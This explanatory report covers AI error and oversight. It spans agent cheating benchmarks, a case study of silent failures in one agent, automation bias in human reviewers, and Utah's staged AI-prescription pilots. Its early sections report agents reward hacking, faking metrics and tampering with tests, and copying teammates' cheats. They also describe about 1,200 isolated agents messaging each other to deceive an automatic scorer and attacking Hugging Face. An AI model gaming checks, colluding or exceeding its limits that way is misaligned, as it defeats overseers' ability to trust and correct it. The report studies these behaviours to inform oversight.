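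| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between 4% and 50% is far too large to be noise, and the rate can vary widely within one company, as it does among Google's three models. Gray Swan chose the scenarios, so an agent with a 4.1% rate will not necessarily cheat on 4.1% of a customer's own tasks. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself.

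Users' reports are a much less reliable measure. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collected 3,607 complaints about agents from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking, 87 as faked metrics and 45 as tampering with tests, and a complaint could have several labels. Nobody verified the events, and users who never noticed the cheating could not have reported it.

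Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any of their teammates' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". On a new problem, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

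In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An organisation that tests an agent alone could therefore badly underestimate a team's error rate. Faisal recounts a real case from July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages during a cybersecurity test, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Agents in the test also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

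### Twenty-two silent incidents in one agent

Wu's study is a rare record of how such failures develop in daily use. The agent it describes ran about 40 scheduled jobs on one Mac, used AI models from eight providers and sent its owner messages through WhatsApp and Discord. The study covers all 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 that reached the live system, stayed silent for a time and ended with a full investigation. Wu sorted them by how the error escaped notice.

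| Mechanism | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The live computer behaves differently from the development machine | 1 | An older command shell disabled a monitoring program's own alarm |
| The code rests on a wrong assumption | 4 | A program read a model's answer by line number, so one missing line shifted every later field |
| A program hides an error or strips out its cause | 5 | A tool broke a new check in eight jobs, and all eight skipped it |
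| A model turns bad input into a convincing story | 4 | A digest reported a crisis that had not happened |
| Someone omits a step, or a diagnostic tool cannot see the fault | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

Wu and Claude, the AI model that helped build the system, sorted the cases with no independent check. Claude also helped write the investigations and drafted the paper. Others might well sort some cases differently, since one incident can involve several mechanisms.

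The invented crisis began with a malformed character in text that the agent had collected from the web. A nightly job sent about 290 notes to a language model to be summarized, then asked a model to look for themes across the results. The malformed character crashed the program while it was writing one of these requests, so only part of the request went out. The software that relays requests to the model rejected the incomplete request with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".

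That should have ended in an ordinary error. But the job printed its error messages to the same output channel as its results, and the next program saved everything on that channel as summaries. The model that looked for themes then received a file of error messages, with instructions to find something interesting in it. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the agent sent this to its owner as a routine digest. The real attack on Hugging Face came later and was unrelated.

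Wu divides the cause of such an incident into a trigger, an amplifier and a concealer. The trigger is the event that starts it, here the malformed character. The amplifier is the design flaw that lets the problem spread, here the shared output channel. The concealer is the missing safeguard that would have exposed the problem, here a check on whether the saved text was a summary or an error message. Removing bad characters would have fixed only the trigger, and web content will always contain other triggers. A three-character edit sent error messages to a separate channel, which stopped the problem from spreading.

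The shortest incident lasted 13 hours. The agent mistakenly saved some notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, which its own software treated as a control file. The file's contents made the model answer every message with a short code meaning "nothing to report", which the software deleted before sending, so the owner got no replies.

The longest failure lasted 60 days. Backups to an external drive kept failing because macOS had denied scheduled programs the access they needed. It had also denied access to the diagnostic tools, so they returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. Wu tested and rejected six explanations before finding the cause in the operating system's own log. Code complexity had little effect on how long failures lasted. The longest occurred where no tests ran, such as in the computer's security settings. Some failures may have outlasted the study, so the longest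 could have lasted well over 60 days.

A person discovered roughly 70% of the cases by reading the output, often from a small clue such as a digest that looked shallow or had not arrived. That share may be high partly because the owner was unusually attentive. Wu now sets aside half an hour a week to read the agent's messages as an ordinary user would.

Wu then asked whether the system's audit, a daily run of hundreds of automatic checks, could have prevented the first 15 incidents. It could have given a partial warning of two but fully caught none. This result is partly due to selection, because the list excludes failures that a test or the audit stopped in time. In 12 of the 15 cases, no check covered the kind of problem involved, so running the existing checks more often would not have helped.

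The audit did better at preventing repeat failures. Wu judged that the checks added after each incident would give at least half protection against the same kind of failure in 13 of the 15 cases. This is the builders' own assessment, but later events give it some support. One early bug was a missing line that a program needed to load a component. Wu fixed only that program, and two days later an automated tool introduced the same mistake into eight others. When Wu instead added an automatic scan of all the code for a known mistake, the study recorded no repeats.

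## Why human reviewers miss errors

Most reviewers have more to check than the owner of Wu's agent did, and less reason to be suspicious. In the insurer example, clerks were assumed to catch 70% of the wrong refusals they see, but real catch rates vary. They fall when errors are rare, when the machine is usually right, and when reviewers see the machine's answer before working out their own. Improving an automated system makes its errors rarer, so it can also make reviewers less likely to catch those that remain.

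### Following wrong advice

Automation bias causes two kinds of error. A reviewer may accept a wrong output (an error of commission), as when a clerk signs off a refusal based on an outdated policy code. A reviewer may also miss a problem because the system raised no alarm (an error of omission), as when a nurse is reassured by the lack of a sepsis alert.

In a 2023 experiment on errors of commission, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The ratings used BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, the first ten ratings were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

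| Radiologists | Scans rated correctly when the AI was right | Scans rated correctly when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the wrongly labelled scans. No real AI was used, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from one. It also compared right advice with wrong advice, so the drop in accuracy combines the help from right advice with the harm from wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals that separated these effects by also measuring baseline accuracy. It found that correct AI advice made a right decision much more likely, but wrong advice pushed accuracy below the baseline.

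Language models give wrong advice in fluent prose, and warning doctors about this doesn't fully protect them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. The 44 doctors had all taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

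Doctors given ChatGPT recommendations that were flawed in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for doctors given only sound ones, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT. If the sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, and the gap on those cases was about 28 points. Doctors in practice would presumably see wrong recommendations far less often, which would reduce the average loss but also give them less reason to be suspicious.

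Some evidence from real clinics suggests that doctors don't copy a chatbot's output wholesale. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a classifier could hardly distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. The result is weak evidence about errors, though, because a few wrong suggestions accepted among many right ones would barely change the notes as a whole.

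### Complacency when there is other work to do

Complacency means checking a machine's output less closely than the job requires, usually because the machine has been reliable so far. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found that it appears mostly when people have other tasks to do at the same time. Someone who is also flying the plane or answering the phone has limited attention and will direct it where it seems to be needed, rather than to a machine that hasn't failed for a month.

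Complacency affected experts as well as novices, and practice did not eliminate it. People noticed more failures when the machine's reliability varied over time than when it stayed constant. This finding is hard to apply to a good system, since operators would not make it less reliable to keep reviewers attentive.

Parasuraman and Manzey thought that complacency and automation bias overlap a good deal, and that both come largely from how people allocate attention. The difference still matters in an office, where a clerk who works through refusals between phone calls may not look at the policy at all, while one with nothing else to do may look at it and still defer to the software.

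### Rare errors and wandering attention

Reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even when no machine advice misleads them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), using a simplified version of airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

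Professionals, too, miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare, at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one sitting, so half the cases showed cancer, and they missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in daily work, so those seven were not especially hard to see.

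In the second reading, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient was waiting, which might have affected the comparison. But carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because it should have made them perform worse in the laboratory than with apparently real patients.

Some kinds of error are also much rarer than others, which can make them harder to catch. Players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The insurer's clerks might therefore spot most common mistakes, such as a misread date, and still pass nearly every refusal caused by one unusual policy code.

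Researchers disagree about why rarity has this effect. Signal detection theory distinguishes between sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a target from a non-target, and the criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, but it made people much more willing to answer "nothing there". Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average shift may be smaller.

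The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A reviewer who keeps hearing that cases were fine may likewise demand more and more evidence before objecting to one.

Attention also drifts. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge cited laboratory work showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested whether mind wandering could account for the low-prevalence effect. Sixty people each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. After one in four searches, they were asked whether they had been thinking about the task or something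 else. People whose minds had wandered were less accurate, and in most of the analyses mind wandering explained most of the effect.

That result relies on people reporting their own thoughts. Dewis and colleagues also gave no feedback on accuracy, which may have increased the share of the effect due to wandering attention. The cause matters for organising review because shorter sessions should help reviewers whose minds wander, but reviewers who want strong evidence before objecting will still pass doubtful cases even when rested.

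Improving the machine still helps customers, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as they become rarer. Suppose the insurer's engineers cut the error rate from 1% to 0.1%, and clerks still read all 10,000 claims each month. If the clerks kept catching 70% of wrong refusals, the number they miss would fall from 30 to 3. If they caught only 50% because errors were rarer, they would miss 5. Customers would still be much better off, but the clerks would stop only 5 wrong refusals a month, down from 70, for the same amount of reading.

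### Losing the skill to check

Bainbridge's half-hour limit comes from her paper *Ironies of Automation*, which also makes a broader argument about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, who must watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skill fades without practice, and operators no longer practise the tasks the machine does. When they do take over, something unusual has happened, and handling it requires more skill than routine work.

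She added that the first automated plants relied on skills their operators had acquired by running the process by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. The insurer may face the same problem in a few years. A clerk who spent a decade deciding claims can see at a glance that a renewed policy hasn't lapsed, but someone hired only to approve the software's decisions may never learn the policies well enough to do so.

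The best-known evidence from medicine is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), a study of four Polish centres that had begun using AI to point out adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. A few months of assistance may have weakened the skills of even these experienced doctors. However, the study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could account for some of the fall.

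### What users of coding agents check

A coding agent can take hundreds of actions in a session, so its users have to decide how many to look at. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026, when it asked permission before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

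These figures could mean that people check less as they come to trust the agent. More actions take effect before anyone has looked at them, and interruptions may have risen only because experienced users set harder tasks, where more goes wrong. Anthropic favours a different reading, in which experienced users stop approving each step and instead actively monitor the agent, making fewer but better-chosen checks and stepping in when it matters.

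The data cannot show whether experienced users catch a larger share of mistakes, because they count interruptions, not mistakes. Suppose half of all interruptions stop a real mistake, so that in 1,000 turns new users stop 25 mistakes and experienced users stop 45. If the agent made 50 mistakes for each group, new users caught 50% and experienced users caught 90%. If the agent instead made 150 mistakes for experienced users because their tasks were harder, they caught only 30%. The interruption figures would be the same in both cases, so researchers would need to count the missed mistakes to know which was true.

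The assumed figure of one half is also a guess. Among the common reasons for interrupting Claude, 32% of cases involved missing context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they already had what they needed. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to stay, and they may have supervised it differently from the start.

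*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test of how often people refuse dangerous commands. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and in August 2026 Anthropic began replacing the prompts with the classifier by default on most individual and team plans.

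Approving every action was therefore a weak check, at least for these testers, and an experienced user who stops doing it may lose little. This weakens the simple version of the "less checking" reading. It doesn't show that such users catch more errors by watching and interrupting, because the experiment didn't require anyone to do that.

The testers also worked on a practice project where a bad command couldn't harm their own files, so developers at work may be more careful. Anthropic was evaluating its own product. The programmer Simon Willison, writing about the change in August 2026, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims that the new mode resists malicious instructions.

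Users seem to review larger decisions more carefully. They approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work. Users may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% does not measure how often they catch errors, but it shows that they are not approving plans out of habit.

### Testing the remedies

Having reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's could reduce automation bias, but a trial with doctors found no clear benefit. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with 70 US doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who answered first and then revised scored 82%, and doctors without AI scored 75%. The difference between the two orders could easily be chance, and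 the trial was too small to detect one much below ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first.

This is weaker evidence against judging before seeing the AI's answer than it looks. The AI alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it, so a doctor who deferred to it would usually have gained. In the group that answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose after the AI's input in 52 cases and fell in 12. The study also included no deliberately planted wrong advice, and judging first is meant to protect against wrong advice.

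In the trial, the doctors' answers also sometimes influenced the AI, even though its instructions told it to ignore them. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of those cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48%, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An organisation that wants an independent opinion from a model should not show it the reviewer's answer.

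Independence between reviewers matters just as much. If a second clerk also catches 70% of wrong refusals, and misses them independently of the first, only 9 in 100 get through instead of 30. Clerks who see the same explanation on the same screen will tend to miss the same errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments in which two people searching together did no better with rare targets. Double reading is more established in breast screening, and Sweden's MASAI trial compared AI-supported screening with it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with known cancers inserted, a form of seeded error, caught no more cancers than double screening did.

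Requiring the machine to give evidence with each output should help if a reviewer can check the evidence quickly. For example, if a refusal cites the policy's renewal date, the clerk can look up that date. A paragraph of reasoning may only make a wrong answer more convincing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more when an output is hard to verify.

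Showing reviewers an outside estimate of reliability has worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial in which 72 doctors assessed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of them deliberately wrong. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three models from other families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. Because the trial tested both cues together, it can't show whether the traffic light contributed to the improvement. The traffic light would also falsely reassure doctors when the other models shared ChatGPT's mistake.

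Making reviewers more suspicious can cause other errors. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 that when AI alone outperformed people, adding a person to double-check it significantly lowered performance. The article attributes this partly to lost skill and partly to experts overriding correct advice. In the visual-search experiments, the only remedy that worked was inserting short bursts of common targets with feedback. People then found more of the rare targets, but they also raised more false alarms.

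Parasuraman and Manzey's findings most directly support reducing reviewers' workload, since complacency grows when reviewers have other things to do. Extra time alone may not be enough, as forcing people to answer more slowly did not improve their search for rare targets. Results from Anthropic's testers give a rough idea of how much reviewers could gain from avoiding long runs of prompts. Testers who saw the dangerous command early in the session were more than three times as likely to catch it as those who saw it after 50 prompts, but about five in six of the early group still approved it.

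## Testing a system before it acts without review

Before an organisation reduces review, it needs to know how often its system is wrong. It usually estimates this by having people check the outputs, but the estimate is too low if they miss errors. For example, if an insurer's clerks catch 70 of every 100 claims that its software wrongly refuses, the insurer records the other 30 as correct decisions.

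Most organisations release a system in stages. They run it on past cases with known answers, then on live cases in shadow mode. Next, the system acts only after a person approves each output. If that goes well, outputs take effect at once and people review all of them afterwards. Eventually people review only a sample.

### What each stage can reveal

The insurer could begin by running its software on 20,000 claims that it settled last year. This is quick, harms nobody and covers every unusual policy in the archive. But some of the clerks' recorded decisions were wrong. A wrongful refusal that was never appealed looks correct in the records, so software that repeats the mistake is marked as right. Old records can also make a system look more accurate than it is in other ways, as the antibiotic orders did with Epic's first sepsis model. Last year's claims also contain none of this year's policy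 codes.

In shadow mode, the software receives current claims through the real data feeds while clerks continue to decide them. This reveals missing fields and late files, and might reveal the out-of-date table entry if a claim under that code arrives. Shadow mode can't show how people would respond to the software's decisions, such as whether claimants would appeal against refusals or fraudsters would change their methods, because those decisions don't take effect.

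AI agents are harder still to test in shadow mode. A claims agent might decide to email a garage for an invoice, but the email isn't sent, so no reply comes and the test ends after one step. Developers can simulate the garage, but the test's reliability then depends on how realistic the simulation is.

When a person must approve every output, the system can handle real claims while someone can still stop a mistake. Each correction also gives the engineers a labelled error. But clerks who see a proposed refusal may defer to it, so the results of this stage reflect the clerks' judgement as well as the software's performance. Corrections can also hide later errors. If a clerk fixes a wrong date early in a claim, the clerk never sees what the software would have done with the wrong date.

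Reviewing every decision afterwards takes as much reading as approving it beforehand, but it lets the insurer see what happens when the system acts alone, including how claimants react and how far an error spreads before someone catches it. However, every error takes effect before anyone reviews it. The insurer can reverse a refusal with a second letter, but a review the next morning may come too late for a patient who has already taken the wrong drug.

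Sampling can continue for as long as the system runs, but it is a poor way to find out whether the system is safe enough to release, because a small sample contains few of the rare errors.

### What makes a comparison fair

A fair test uses cases that the developers did not use to build or adjust the system. Splitting an archive at random may not be enough, because claims from the same storm can end up in both halves. Testing on a later period than the training data is harder and more realistic. A test set also becomes less reliable with reuse. If engineers adjust the software after every run until the score stops rising, they have partly fitted it to the test claims. A language model's training data may also include published test cases.

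Reviewers should also reach their own answer before they see the system's. When clerks are shown a proposed decision and asked to approve it, a high agreement rate may partly reflect deference. The insurer could measure agreement more accurately by having other clerks decide a few hundred randomly chosen claims from the original documents alone.

When testers compare a system's decisions with a person's, they need to check some of the agreements as well as the disagreements, because the system and the person can make the same mistake. Suppose the software and a clerk independently decide 1,000 claims and give the same answer on 950. A senior assessor examines the other 50 and finds the software wrong on 30, which gives an error rate of 3%. If the software and the clerk were both wrong on 10 of the 950, the true rate is 4%, but the assessor can't discover that from the 50 disagreements. The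 sample of agreements has to be large, since a random 100 would contain only about one of those shared errors.

Researchers who evaluate medical tests use the term "discrepant analysis" for rechecking only the cases where a new test and an existing one disagree. Alula Hadgu criticised the method in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (1996) because it tends to make the new test look more accurate than it is.

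### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has written staged release into legal agreements. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can arrange for the state to temporarily relax a rule for one company so that a product can run under supervision. The best documented case is Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. A patient proves their identity, photographs the old label or bottle, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. The AI then recommends renewal or passes the case to a physician.

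Doctronic's evidence before launch was a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Experts reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed and judged the AI's performance superior in 36.1% of them. If the AI and the clinician had made the same wrong diagnosis, it would have counted as a match. The study also tested diagnosis of new complaints, which is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood-pressure drug. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), argued that Utah should have asked for data on refills before the launch.

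Accounts differ on how much review Doctronic's AI must undergo. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) described physician review for the first 250 patients. Fortune (2026) and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gave the figure as 250 prescriptions for each category of drug.

The two versions correspond to an original rule and an amended one. The parties signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* in October 2025, despite its title. It has three phases:

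- In phase one, a physician approves every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy.
- In phase two, the AI sends renewals directly, and physicians review every one for the next 1,000 patients afterwards.
- In phase three, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The state later changed the condition for leaving phase one. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group, and the office must still approve the move. The office describes the old threshold as 250 prescriptions in total, but the threshold in the signed text was 250 patients. These counts can differ considerably because one patient may renew several drugs.

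Phase two has caused similar confusion. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check on 10% of cases, but that is close to what the signed agreement requires in phase three. In the state's April 2026 account, which fits the agreement, clinicians review prescriptions soon after issue in phase two, and random sampling is used only in phase three.

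Doctronic was still in phase one in mid-July 2026, six months after the launch, with physicians reviewing every refill. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the company expected to move to full automation soon. The agreement's first term ran until October 2026, and the state would have to approve any extension.

Two other Utah pilots use the same stages with different thresholds. Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, and the Utah Department of Commerce has published its thresholds. Nolla Health's AI issues first prescriptions, but only for acne treatments applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported its approval in October 2026, and *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) gives the stages.

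| Company | A physician approves each prescription first | Physicians review every prescription afterwards | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 patients as signed; now 250 prescriptions per medication group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |
| Legion Health | 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Monthly random samples |
| Nolla Health | 100 patients | A stage covering 500 patients, with daily review | Weekly samples |

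Nolla's lower thresholds are easier to defend because a poor choice of acne cream usually does less harm than a wrongly renewed blood thinner, and because the AI can choose only from treatments approved in advance. But it has to judge a condition from photographs and a questionnaire, with no earlier doctor's decision to rely on. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. If that rate held, clinicians would disagree with up to 20 of the prescriptions for 500 patients, and those prescriptions would already have been issued.

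Doctronic's signed agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. Legion's requirements are stricter and include 98% agreement over 250 requests. Legion could still pass with four disagreements, a result compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 3.6%.

### Doctronic's first five months

Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and the first physician to review each recommendation agreed 91% of the time. In the other cases, that physician asked for more information and a second physician then reviewed the case. At least one physician found renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small and that the physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state had started an independent review.

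Agreement rose from 91% to 97% because the second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. Out of every 100 recommended renewals, the first physician approved 91 and questioned 9, and the second approved about 6 of those 9. Nobody rechecked the 91, so the second review could not lower the agreement rate.

If the second physician had read all 100 cases and objected to 6 that the first had approved, each physician would have agreed with the AI 91 times, at least one of them 97 times, and both 85 times. Doctronic could have reported any of these three figures from the same reviews. The second opinions are still useful, because they suggest that some of the first physicians' questions were unnecessary. Estimating the error rate would also require the second physician to read a random sample of the approved cases without knowing what the first had decided.

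Either figure would have been below Legion's 98%. This doesn't prove that Doctronic's AI is less safe, since its list of drugs is much wider and a request for more information is a mild form of disagreement. About three months after launch, the office reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* status note that Doctronic had rated its disagreements as posing no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident.

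The AI declined to recommend renewal in the remaining 28% of cases. When it referred a case to a physician for clinical reasons, physicians judged the referral appropriate 69% of the time and overly cautious 31% of the time. The main harm of an unnecessary referral is a delay for the patient, so it is a safer error than wrongly recommending renewal. But unnecessary referrals also give Doctronic a reason to make the AI less cautious, and Adam Oskowitz, one of its founders, has said the company can tune the AI to approve more renewals.

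All of these judgements rested on the information the AI had gathered, so physicians could agree with the AI and still miss the same facts it had missed. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists facts that a full health record may contain and a pharmacy record does not, such as a recent kidney test, a new pregnancy or a note that another doctor had stopped the drug. Patients may not mention them. A fair test would have included some cases that a physician with the full record decided separately.

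In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the prescription-refill pilot immediately. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew without one can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

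The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. It also invites the board to examine the data and comment on future proposals.

That reply is a fair answer about phase one, provided the approving physicians notice the AI's mistakes. It is weaker on the later phases, which are the board's main concern. The memorandum two weeks later addressed these more directly. It conceded that missing records matter most in long-term illness, but pointed out that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny either, with a covering doctor working through a queue of requests. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and adding screening questions before each renewal of certain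 blood thinners. Leaving things as they were also carried a risk, because patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need.

### How much a clean record proves

If reviewers check 250 outputs and find no errors, the true error rate could still be well above zero, because a flawed system can pass a short test by luck. If the error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n correct outputs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The insurer's software, which is wrong 1% of the time, would process 250 claims without an error about 8% of the time. Clerks who miss three errors in ten would find no errors in 250 claims about 17% of the time.

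To find the highest error rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually ask which value of p would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of clean cases needed to support a claim that the error rate is below p:

**n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p**

The approximation, known as the "rule of three", works because ln(0.05) is very nearly −3 and, for a small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. For 250 clean cases, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 1.2% at 95% confidence. If reviewers catch only a share s of the errors, the record reflects only the errors they would have caught, so we divide the limit by s. With a catch rate of 70%, the limit rises to 1.7%.

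| Cases with no error found | Upper limit if reviewers catch every error | Upper limit if they catch 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.85% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.43% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.014% |

The true error rate may be much lower than these limits, but a few hundred cases are too few to show that. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year. At an error rate of 1.2%, 240 of 20,000 renewals would be wrong. Finding one error in the first 250 renewals would raise the limit to 1.9%.

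Showing that a system's error rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without an error, or three months of the insurer's claims with clerks reading every one. A system with an error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass this test only 5% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, its error rate would have to be about 1 in 285,000.

### What weakens the bound

The limit applies to the average case, and the error rate may be much higher for some groups of drugs. Doctronic's signed drug list sorts the medicines into about nine classes. If 250 reviewed prescriptions were spread evenly across them, each class would have about 28, and 28 cases without an error only support an error rate below about 10%. Rarely prescribed drugs would have even fewer cases. The state therefore improved the test by requiring 250 prescriptions in each medication group, although a group can still contain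 a dangerous drug with only a few cases.

Testing each group separately creates more chances for a bad group to pass. A group with a true error rate of 1.2% has a 5% chance of producing 250 cases without an error. If nine groups each had that error rate, there would be a 37% chance that at least one of them passed.

Cases that share a cause also provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients came back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If 250 prescriptions came from 125 patients, and a mistake about a patient's history affected both renewals, the test would contain only 125 independent cases and the upper limit would double to 2.4%. In the insurer's case, a thousand claims under ordinary policy codes provide no evidence about the one outdated entry.

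The patients in a test may also differ from those who come later. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged that nobody yet knew how the people who chose to use Doctronic differed from other patients. Early users of a new service may be more comfortable with technology and better at describing their medicines, so an error-free record with them is weaker evidence of how the system will handle a confused patient who takes eight drugs.

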